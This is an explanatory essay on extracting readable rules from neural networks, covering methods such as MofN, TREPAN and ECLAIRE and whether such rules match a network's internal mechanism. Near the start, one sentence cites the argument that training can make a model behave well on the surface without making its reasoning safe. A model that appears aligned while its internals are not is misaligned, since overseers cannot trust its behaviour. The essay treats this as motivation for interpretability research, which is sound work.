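# Rule extraction from neural networks and whether the rules describe the mechanism

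## Three ways a rule can match a network

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into rules that a person can read. A rule in this sense can be an if-then statement, a decision tree, a state machine (a list of states and the moves between them) or a short program. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical parameters, and a single parameter seldom means much by itself, so anyone who wants to know why a network gave a certain answer has to construct the explanation afterwards. Researchers have tried to do this since the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and reports a burst of work in the 1990s, then a decline, then a revival in recent years. Since about 2020, researchers in a neighbouring field, mechanistic interpretability, have also sought a readable account of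 the computation, by looking inside networks for the parts that carry out a given task.

The first motive for extracting rules came from expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules. Getting those rules from human specialists was slow and expensive. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, instead trained a network on examples and used its table of weights as the knowledge base. Such systems justified their conclusions to the user with if-then rules, "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base". Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to an article on these systems that Gallant published in 1988. By the mid-1990s the concern was more general. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never realise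 their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, reviewed the reasons given in that survey. Users want to know how a decision was reached, and a system is hard to accept in air traffic control or surgery if nobody can find the regions where it performs badly. Software engineers want something to compare with a specification, and scientists hope to find relationships they had missed. For language models the main reason is safety. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, hoped that reverse-engineering would explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, report a growing argument that training can make a model behave well on the surface without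 making its reasoning safe, so assurance has to come from the internal mechanism.

These purposes require different things of a rule. Someone who wants a readable replacement for a network needs rules that give good answers, and it hardly matters how the network got its own. Someone who uses a rule to argue that a model will stay safe in an untested situation relies on the rule to describe what happens inside the model. In both the old literature and the new, the question is whether a rule that scores well describes the steps the network takes or only gives the same answers, and whether it still predicts the output after a researcher changes an internal value.

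### The parts of a network

A feedforward network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function f. The result is the unit's activation:

activation = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + bias)

In the simplest case, f is a step function. The unit "fires", meaning its activation is 1, when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and otherwise its activation is 0. A threshold of 2 is the same as a bias of −2. Trained networks mostly use smoother functions, such as the sigmoid, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, because the usual training procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units.

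Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a long list of numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe the processing that follows in terms of a residual stream, a running total at every token position. Each layer computes something from that total and adds the result back in. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. One part of a head's arithmetic determines which positions to draw on, and a separate part determines what information to move. An MLP layer is an ordinary feedforward network with a hidden layer, and it works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next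 token. GPT-3 has 96 layers. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model that researchers in this area often study, has 144 attention heads in all.

Anyone who runs a network on their own machine can see all of these values and change them during a calculation. Ablation means replacing an internal activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input (the last is called resampling) to see what depends on it. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

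### Three strengths of match

The weakest kind of match is agreement on sampled inputs. A rule's fidelity is the share of inputs in a test set for which the rule and the network give the same answer.

Agreement on all inputs is much stronger, since the rule and the network are then the same function. If the inputs are few and discrete, they can all be tried. But thirty yes-or-no inputs already allow more than a billion combinations, and continuous inputs cannot be listed, so the agreement needs a proof. In the 1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* used validity interval analysis, which passes whole ranges of activation values through the network to prove a rule for every input in a region at once. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that language models have too many possible prompts to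 enumerate, and that even someone with full access to the weights ends up measuring on samples.

In the third kind of match, each intermediate step in the rule corresponds to an internal state of the network. Changing that state in the network and making the same change in the rule should then lead to the same new answer. A rule that passes this test is causally faithful, but it may not match the network in the second way. Researchers run intervention tests on samples too, so a rule may get the steps right on nearly every input they try and still disagree with the network on other inputs.

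### Two networks with the same answers

A toy example shows how much the second and third kinds of match can differ. Two networks built from step units take the same three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1.

Network A has one hidden unit. All three of its weights are 1 and its threshold is 2, so it fires when x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2. The network's output is the same as this unit's output.

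Network B has three hidden units. The first fires when x1 and x2 are both 1, the second when x1 and x3 are, and the third when x2 and x3 are. The output unit computes an OR, firing when at least one hidden unit fires.

| x1, x2, x3 | Sum in A | A's answer | B's hidden units | B's answer | B's answer with first unit silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
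| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks match the rule "at least two of the three" on all eight inputs. This is an m-of-n rule, which holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold. Ablating network B's first hidden unit, by fixing it at zero, changes only the answer for (1, 1, 0). The answer for (1, 1, 1) stays positive because the other two units still fire. Ablating network A's only hidden unit changes all four positive answers to negative.

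Two other rules also have perfect fidelity to both networks on every input. The pairs rule is "x1 and x2, or x1 and x3, or x2 and x3". The other is a small decision tree: "if x1 is on, check whether x2 or x3 is on; if x1 is off, check whether both are". But only the pairs rule matches how B works internally, since deleting its first clause changes the rule's answers exactly as silencing B's first unit changes B's. The m-of-n rule matches how A works. The tree matches neither network's workings, because no unit in either one represents "x2 or x3".

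The rule "x1 and at least one of the others" illustrates the weakest kind of match. It disagrees with the network only on (0, 1, 1), one of the eight possible inputs, so its fidelity is 100% on any test set that omits that input.

Units like A's do not need the artificial step function. Alexander and Mozer (1994), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, worked out which weights make a smooth unit compute an m-of-n rule. For a two-of-three rule, all three weights equal p and the bias is −1.5p. With p = 5 and a sigmoid, the activation is about 0.08 when one input is on and about 0.92 when two are, close enough to off and on.

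Real networks also come in pairs like A and B. He and colleagues built two networks that have exactly the same output probabilities two time steps after the input. One is a recurrent network (one with loops) of four noisy units, and the other is a chain that passes its signal along a single path. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish them, no matter how many trials are run. Recording one interior unit is expected to give odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

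That pair was constructed deliberately, but training also produces networks that differ inside. The same researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of six binary digits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. There are only 64 such sequences, and every network reached 100% accuracy. To find out how many hidden units carried the running answer, the researchers used an interchange intervention, which sets chosen internal states to the values they had on another input, and checked whether the output changed to match. Two units were enough for a success rate above 90% in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in the last one. In language models, the evidence has to come from samples of inputs. GPT-2 small and five models that share its architecture but differ from one another only in random seed all pick the right name to finish a sentence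 about Mary and John between 98.9% and 99.8% of the time. GPT-2 small needs three attention heads for the intervention to work, and each of the others needs two. The number of heads is a coarse measure that depends on the threshold, and at 95% some of the five also need three. Two heads in one model might even perform the same computation as three in another. The counts therefore show that equally accurate networks differ inside, but not whether they follow different algorithms.

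In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation's intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer over some range of inputs. Explanatory faithfulness is still slightly weaker than a match under intervention. Suppose somebody adds three hidden units to network A, one for each pair of inputs, and gives their connections to the output a weight of zero. The new units match every step of the pairs rule on all eight inputs, but silencing them doesn't change the output. Gauderis and colleagues therefore reserve "causally faithful" for explanations that remain accurate on data from interventions.

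Other definitions depend more on the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires an interpretation to be an abstraction of the circuit, but calls it "faithful" if its output stays within a set error of the circuit's. Such interpretations are never unique, because a finer or coarser level of description yields another. Circuit faithfulness is a separate measure of how well a network keeps its original output when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit.

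### The taxonomy of 1995

Older work on rule extraction took most of its vocabulary from the survey by Andrews and colleagues, which sorted methods along five dimensions, including the form of the rules and how much computation the algorithm needs. Later surveys mostly adopted the dimension of translucency, which is how much of the network's internal structure a method uses.

Decompositional extraction derives a rule from the weights of each unit, then combines the rules. On network A, it would find one unit with three equal weights, any two of which reach the threshold, and produce the rule "at least two of the three". On network B, it would find three AND units and an OR unit, and combine their rules into the pairs rule.

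Pedagogical extraction learns rules from a network's outputs without examining its internals. The result is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network. The best-known method, TREPAN, produces a decision tree. Because A and B give the same output for every possible input, a deterministic pedagogical method that queries both with the same inputs must produce the same rule for both. That rule cannot match the steps of both networks.

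Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe them as examining the units while producing rules that link inputs directly to outputs. For example, a method might use the weights to select the inputs that matter and then learn the rules from the network's answers. The boundaries between the classes were never very clear, and Zhou notes that a 1998 extension of the survey added a fourth, "compositional" class, mainly for methods that extract state machines from recurrent networks.

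Andrews and colleagues also named four criteria for judging the rules once somebody has them. Zhou gives the first two as formulas. Write N(x) for the network's answer to an input x, R(x) for the rule's answer and h(x) for the correct one, with x drawn from a test set:

fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Fidelity is how closely a rule's outputs match the network's, whereas accuracy is how closely they match the correct answers. A rule that reproduces every output of the network, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity but is only as accurate as the network. Consistency is whether rules extracted after different training sessions of the network classify unseen examples in the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

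For networks A and B, the m-of-n rule, the pairs rule and the tree all give identical answers, so the first three criteria cannot distinguish them. The m-of-n rule is probably the most comprehensible, since it is one rule with three conditions rather than three rules with two conditions each. This applies to network B too, although nothing in B's hidden layer adds up all three inputs. None of the four criteria involves changing anything inside the network. A decompositional method starts from the weights, but the criteria cover only the finished rule's answers and length, not what the method found out about the units.

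## Rules read from the weights of single units

Decompositional extraction starts with the single unit, the easiest part of a network to turn into a rule. If the unit behaves like a step unit, its rule only has to list the inputs that bring the weighted sum up to the threshold. The method then combines the rules by replacing each hidden unit mentioned in an output unit's rule with that hidden unit's own rule.

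### Searching for sufficient inputs

The basic test goes back to Gallant's expert systems of the 1980s. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes it in a network for medical diagnosis. The units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, and each had the value +1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for unknown. Gallant's program added up the contributions of a unit's known inputs and compared the size of that total with the sum of the absolute weights of the unknown inputs. If the total was larger, nothing the user might still report could reverse the answer. To explain a conclusion, the program added the inputs that favoured it to an if-then rule, largest weight first, until the weights in the rule added up to more than all the others. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the first input is enough, because 5 is more than 3 + 1. Doctors judged the rules reasonable, but Gallant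 still regarded the system as a tool for people who build expert systems, because many of the rules were not relevant.

That procedure explains one case at a time. Saito and Nakano, who also worked on medical diagnosis, published a method in 1988 that searches for all the rules. It tried conjunctions (conditions joined by "and") of increasing length against the whole network. For each candidate rule, they switched on the inputs it required and left the rest off, then switched on the inputs it prohibited as well. They accepted the rule if the answer went from yes to no. To keep the search short, they limited the number of conditions, which could let false rules through. If a conclusion requires x1 to be on and x2, x3 and x4 to be off, a search that allows only two prohibited inputs may accept a rule that omits x4. The search also produced too many rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993) report in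 *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that even with a limit of four conditions, it returned more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, applied this kind of search to the units themselves and tested it on a network that detected wind shear from infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik call the general approach subset search. It looks for every minimal set of inputs that guarantees a unit will fire. For example, a step unit might have four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, with weights of 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 0.3, and a threshold of 9. No single input reaches the threshold. Three pairs do, a and b (10.0), a and c (10.1), and b and c (9.9), while any pair that includes d reaches 5.4 at most. Every larger set contains one of the three successful pairs, so the search returns three rules, one for each of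 these pairs.

The algorithm runs a second search for inputs with negative weights. For each successful set of positively weighted inputs, it finds the sets of negatively weighted inputs that would bring the total back below the threshold. The rule then requires at least one input in each of those sets to be off.

Finding these rules is hard because there are so many candidates. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctions, because each input can appear, appear negated or be absent. For a single unit, the sign of each weight rules out one of those options, which leaves 2ⁿ. That is about a million for 20 inputs, and one of Towell and Shavlik's networks had 228 inputs. Sorting the inputs by weight lets the search skip many sets, but the time still grows exponentially. Sometimes the complete list of conjunctions is itself too long. A unit with 20 equal weights that fires when any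 ten inputs are on has 184,756 minimal sets, and the list has to include them all.

### MofN

Those 184,756 conjunctions are equivalent to the single rule "10 of 20". Towell and Shavlik noticed that their own subset program kept producing lists of this kind, and designed an algorithm, MofN, that looks for m-of-n rules directly. (TREPAN later used the same form of condition in its decision trees.) On the unit with weights 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 0.3, it works as follows:

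1. Cluster the weights. Each weight starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here a, b and c form one cluster and d remains alone.
2. Replace every weight by its cluster's average. The weights of a, b and c all become 5.0.
3. Drop the clusters that never matter. The first cluster can contribute 0, 5, 10 or 15, and adding 0.3 never moves any of these totals across the threshold of 9, so d goes. A second check uses the training examples: the algorithm sets each cluster's input to zero in turn and drops the cluster if the unit's state never changes.
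4. Refit the biases. With the weights frozen, a round of ordinary training adjusts each unit's bias to make up for the changes. This unit needs no adjustment.
5. Write the unit as a weighted rule: it fires if 5.0 times the number of true inputs among a, b and c exceeds 9.
6. Simplify. At least two inputs must be true, so the rule becomes "2 of {a, b, c}".

When two clusters remain, the last step can produce several rules. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit with a threshold of 10, four inputs of weight 5.1 and three of weight 3.5 becomes "two of the four", "one of the four and two of the three", or "all of the three". If a unit would need more than five such rules, MofN leaves it in weighted form. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, while that of subset search grows exponentially.

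Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on networks built from rules. Their earlier program, KBANN, translated an approximate set of rules into a network with a named unit for each concept, and ordinary training then corrected the weights. The first task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. It used 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides, half of them promoters, and 14 starting rules from the biological literature that recognised none of the promoters. The second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when making a protein. It used 1,000 sequences and 21 textbook rules that were right 61% of the time. On each task they ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation.

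On promoters, the accuracy of MofN's rules on unseen sequences did not differ significantly from that of the networks, and it was significantly better than that of the rules from every other method tested. On splice junctions, MofN's rules were as accurate as the networks and C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees from data. Subset search did much worse on splice junctions, and it needed 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik print in full a MofN rule set for promoters, which has nine rules extracted from a network of about 3,000 connections. However, they call the rules "somewhat murky", and five of the nine are still in weighted form.

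Fidelity, measured on the training examples, was 99% for MofN on promoters and 93% on splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for subset search. But when the promoter network was wrong, MofN's rules gave the same wrong answer only 10% of the time. There were two possible answers, so the rules were right in the other 90% of those cases. There were probably few such cases, since a trained network makes few mistakes on its training data, but they are the ones where an accurate description of the network and an accurate description of the task would give different answers.

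An experiment on the artificial MONKS problems had a similar result. Each problem involves classifying 432 imaginary figures with six features each, and the correct rule is known. In the second problem, a figure counts as a monk if exactly two of six listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik corrupted the correct rules, built networks from the corrupted versions, and increased the amount of training data until the networks and the extracted rules classified all 432 figures correctly. MofN recovered the original rules exactly in four of five trials on the first problem, and every time it learned the concept on the second. In all but one trial, the extracted rules classified every figure correctly with less training data than the network needed, so with some amounts of data the rules were perfect while the network they came from still made mistakes. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to MofN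 removing small weights that reflect coincidences in the training data. Removing them helps someone who wants good rules for recognising promoters, but those weights were part of how the network computed its answers.

### Where the assumptions fail

Reading rules from weights depends on units being close to fully on or fully off. Suppose an output unit has a threshold of 4 and takes input from two hidden units, each with a weight of 5. If both hidden units are at 0.45, the sum is 4.5 and the output unit fires, but a rule that treats 0.45 as "off" predicts that it won't fire. Hidden units often take such intermediate values. Bochereau and Bourgine trained a network to choose the opening call in bridge. Baron reports that four of its hidden units each specialised in one suit, while the input to another rose in proportion to the number of points in the hand. Treating that unit as simply on or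 off discards the number of points.

The methods also assume that each unit has one meaning. In KBANN networks, units take their names from the starting rules, and Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings usually survived training. They also note that if the starting rules lack a concept the task needs, the network adapts an existing unit to cover the gap, and the unit's old name becomes misleading. Units in an ordinary network have no names, and a feature that matters to people may be spread over many units, each of which also contributes to other features. A rule can correctly describe when such a unit fires and still be useless to readers, because they don't know what the firing means.

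The third assumption, that weights form clusters, mostly holds in KBANN networks because the starting rules give many connections the same weight. Where it fails, averaging the weights changes the function the unit computes. If the threshold in the worked example were 9.95 instead of 9, "a and b" and "a and c" would still fire the unit, but "b and c", at 9.9, would not. MofN would still produce "2 of {a, b, c}". Refitting the bias cannot fix this, because averaging makes the three inputs interchangeable. Alexander and Mozer avoided clustering by comparing a unit's actual weights with templates, one for each possible m-of-n rule, and choosing the best match. The number of templates is manageable, growing in proportion to n² for n inputs, but the method still returns the nearest m-of-n rule even if the unit does not compute one.

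### Changing the network first

Another response was to make the network fit the assumptions, as in a method Setiono and Liu published in 1995. During training, a penalty pushes the weights towards zero, and the method repeatedly removes connections the network doesn't need. It then groups the activation values of each hidden unit on the training data and allows only one value per group. For instance, a unit whose activations bunch around 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 can afterwards take only those three values. The network is trained further to recover lost accuracy, and the method then searches for rules among the few connections and hidden states that remain. It produced concise rules from networks with few hidden units.

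Blasig's 1994 method pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3. For example, a unit with weights of 6 and a bias of −9 fits Alexander and Mozer's pattern for "at least two" by construction. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (2017), González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrained deep networks to make rules easier to extract.

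In each case the rules describe the altered network. This is fine if the altered network is the one that people go on to use. But if somebody prunes a copy, extracts rules from it and presents them as an account of the original, the errors from pruning and from extraction can add up. If the altered network agrees with the original on 95% of inputs and the rules agree with the altered network on 98%, the rules may disagree with the original on up to 7%. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the original used the same steps, because retraining can move a computation to other units. MofN has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its fifth step re-expresses a network exactly, but the earlier averaging, deletion and refitting have already changed the network that Towell and Shavlik trained.

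### Proving a rule for a whole region

Validity interval analysis, which Thrun published in 1995, leaves the network as it is and tries to prove that a proposed rule holds for every input in a region. A simple version of the idea, which Gallant also used, works forwards through the layers. For example, the rule might be "if x1 is at least 0.8, the answer is yes, whatever x2 is", where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. One hidden unit has a weight of 10 on x1 and a bias of −5, so its sum lies between 3 and 5 over the region, and its sigmoid activation lies between 0.95 and 0.99. The other hidden unit has a weight of 4 on x2 and a bias of −2, so its activation lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If the output unit has weights of 6 and −2 and a bias of −3, its lowest possible sum is 6 × 0.95 − 2 × 0.88 − 3, or about 0.9. The sum is therefore positive everywhere in the region, which proves the rule without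 testing individual inputs.

The arithmetic treats the hidden units as if they varied independently, so it can fail to confirm a true rule. Suppose two hidden units have the same input, weight and bias, and the output sum is the first activation minus the second plus 0.1. The sum is always 0.1, but the intervals allow any value from −0.9 to 1.1. Thrun's method can still prove that the sum is positive, because it also works backwards. It assumes that the rule's conclusion is false, here that the sum is zero or less, and calculates which activations would make that possible. It does this with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows. The first activation could be at most 0.9 and the second at least 0.1. Since both depend on the same input, these limits narrow the range of the input, and both activations must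 then lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The next round narrows them to between 0.2 and 0.8. After a few more rounds no value is possible, and this contradiction proves the rule.

Thrun found rules for continuous inputs by starting from a training example and widening the range of one input at a time, proving the rule again after each step. Baron describes a less careful method by Saito and Nakano, which also grew a box around an example but varied each input while holding the others fixed, leaving most of the box untested. Thrun's method guarantees the rules it proves, but it fails to confirm some true rules because intervals only partly capture how units vary together, and the rules it does prove are often narrower than they need to be.

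The method proves that a rule agrees with the network for all inputs in a region, but it gives no information about the network's steps, so it could prove the same rule for networks A and B. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) classes the method as pedagogical even though it uses every weight, which is reasonable because its rules involve only inputs and outputs.

Rule extraction also has limits that no algorithm is likely to escape. Golea (1996) showed in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* that it is NP-hard in the worst case, so a fast general method would also solve a very large family of search problems for which no fast method is known. Even checking a rule can be this hard. Step units can compute AND, OR and NOT, so anyone can build a network that evaluates a given logical formula. The rule "this network always answers no" is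 true exactly when no combination of inputs satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a combination exists is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. The difficulty comes from combining units, since checking a rule for a single unit is easy because one addition gives the worst case.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to networks of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. It examines whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it covers every input. Both questions are at least as hard as checking one rule, and they are co-NP-hard (the equivalent of NP-hard for problems where one counterexample is enough for a "no") when the rules can describe regions by combinations of linear inequalities. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

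### From one hidden layer to many

Most methods from the 1990s assumed a single hidden layer. DeepRED, by Zilke and colleagues, extended an earlier algorithm, CRED, to networks with any number of hidden layers. It fits decision trees to recorded activations instead of searching over weights. The first tree predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer, using conditions such as "unit 2 is above 0.5". For each condition, the algorithm fits another tree that uses the layer below to predict whether the condition holds, and it repeats this down to the inputs. It then substitutes the rules into one another to produce a single list of rules that predict the network's answer from its inputs.

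Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks. Of 141 runs, 65 (46%) exceeded the limit of 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours. On a network with 784 inputs that distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from other digits, only four of 21 runs finished, all with unimportant inputs removed beforehand. The best result came from a network that computes whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly, while a decision tree fitted only to the network's answers never did better than chance on unseen inputs. DeepRED succeeded because each small part of the network combines only a few values, so the examples only had to cover the combinations within each part. However, Zilke and colleagues had constructed this network by hand, so its parts were unusually orderly. On one of the trained networks,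 the tree fitted only to the answers did much better than DeepRED.

The final rules for the hand-built network consist of 128 conjunctions of eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total, with one conjunction for every input whose answer is yes. The network computes its answer in stages. The intermediate trees showed those stages, but the substitution removed them from the final rules.

Substitution also makes DeepRED slow. If a rule has three conditions and each expands into four rules about the layer below, the result is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and DeepRED must expand all of their conditions again at the next layer. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this with an algorithm named ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It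 then learns rules that predict from the inputs when the whole "if" part of each of those rules is true. If four input rules replace the "if" part of a three-condition rule, the result is four rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE combines the rules from all the layers into one set and classifies each input by majority vote. Its running time grows polynomially with the amount of data and the size of the network.

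They compared ECLAIRE with DeepRED, with REM-D (an optimised version of DeepRED), and with a pedagogical baseline that fits rules only to the network's outputs. The table gives average fidelity over five data splits, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among ten | 91.4% (87) | 88.2% (3,337) | 88.1% (9,150) | 53.0% (1, empty) |
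| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 94.7% (48) | 92.3% (1,573) | 92.3% (4,141) | 93.0% (22) |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 89.4% (30) | 89.4% (71) | 89.3% (599) | 89.3% (13) |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 87.4% (396) | 81.1% (3,617) | 81.0% (5,143) | 85.4% (58) |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.6% (1,485) | 87.3% (1,183) | 86.4% (263) | 94.1% (151) |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 55.7% (1,219) | 4.0% (13,144) | 4.1% (16,203) | 60.3% (468) |

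ECLAIRE clearly improves on the older decompositional methods. On the XOR task it took four seconds, while REM-D took about two minutes and DeepRED more than six. Except on XOR, which decision trees are known to handle poorly, looking inside the network gained at most two percentage points of fidelity over the method in the last column and always required more rules. On letters it did worse, though a variant of ECLAIRE that also learns directly from the input features reached 64.7%. The letter network itself was 95% accurate, so none of these rule sets describes it well.

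ECLAIRE also never describes how one layer produces the next, which DeepRED did, at least in its intermediate rules. It handles each hidden layer separately, in any order, and uses the layers as extra training data for a rule learner. This is a reasonable way to get better rules, but the rules no longer describe the network's steps.

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) kept to the older aim and searched layer by layer for m-of-n rules for the hidden features of deep image-processing networks. The search measured the trade-off between a rule's complexity and its error, and found rules close to the best available trade-off. The internal layers often had no rules that were both simple and accurate enough, apparently because of the features themselves rather than a poor search.

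### An early form of circuit analysis

MofN was already a form of circuit analysis in several ways. It gave each unit a function, kept the connections that mattered and described how the units combined. In step 3, Towell and Shavlik set one cluster's input to zero and looked for a change, which would now be called an ablation, but they used it to decide what to delete. They checked only whether the next unit changed state on the training examples, in a network whose weights they had already averaged. After extracting the rules, they measured only accuracy, fidelity and length.

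An intervention test on the original network would have been easy to run. One of the promoter rules is "promoter if minus-10 and minus-35", where the two conditions are named hidden units that respond to particular regions of the DNA. A researcher could take a sequence that turns the minus-35 unit on but leaves the minus-10 unit off, force the minus-10 unit on, and see whether the network's answer changes to "promoter", as the rule implies. Repeating this over many sequences and units would have tested whether the rules were causally faithful. The rules might well have passed, since these networks began as rules and training mostly preserved the meanings of the units. There is much less reason to expect this of ordinary networks. Zilke and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues didn't run such a test either. DeepRED's intermediate rules would have allowed it, but its final rules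 and ECLAIRE's mention only inputs, so they don't imply anything about the effect of changing a hidden unit.

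## Decision trees fitted to a network's answers

Pedagogical extraction needs no assumptions about what single units do. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the target is the network's own function. Their algorithm, TREPAN, runs inputs through the network and fits a decision tree to the answers. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, notes that the name stands for "Trees parroting networks". TREPAN does not examine the network's internals, so it works just as well on other kinds of classifier.

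Tree-learning programs such as C4.5 run short of examples as the tree grows. With 303 patients and even splits, a node four levels down has about 19 left, too few to choose a good test. TREPAN can generate any number of new patient records and use the network to label them.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

1. Label the training data. The network classifies every training example, and its answers then count as correct, including its mistakes.
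2. Pick a leaf to expand. TREPAN scores each leaf n by reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 95%, scores 0.02. A leaf that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 70%, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. Most tree-learning programs instead finish one branch before starting the next.
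3. Generate inputs. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach the leaf, TREPAN makes up the difference with synthetic ones. It draws each feature at random from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path from the root. If the path requires x1 to be on and at least one of x2 and x3 to be on, every synthetic input satisfies both conditions.
4. Choose a test. TREPAN finds the single-feature test that best separates the network's classes, using the same measure as C4.5, and then tries to improve it into an m-of-n test. Each step adds one condition and either keeps m the same or raises it by one.
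5. Check the new leaves. A leaf is final if there is less than a 5% chance that its commonest class covers less than 95% of the inputs that reach it. TREPAN queries the network with further inputs until it can decide.
6. Stop at 15 internal nodes, the size of a full tree with four levels of tests, or earlier if every leaf is final.

For networks A and B from the toy example, the search in step 4 could start with "x1", improve it to "1 of {x1, x2}", and then reach "2 of {x1, x2, x3}". The resulting tree would have one test and perfect fidelity.

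Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters in DNA (468 sequences), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 members). They made the last task harder by removing the most informative vote. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. All the percentages in the table come from test examples.

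| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

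TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They also beat the trees from ID2-of-3, a program that learns m-of-n tests directly from data, so the form of the tests doesn't explain the gain. Node counts slightly understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees, since one m-of-n test can list many features. Even so, its protein-coding trees listed 36 features on average, compared with 155 for C4.5.

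These are good results for anyone who wants a readable classifier. The trees varied more in how well they described the networks. The tree repeated about 90% of its network's mistakes on heart disease, but only about 40% on promoters. These rates can be calculated from the percentages in the table because each task has two possible answers.

### Queries that resemble no real case

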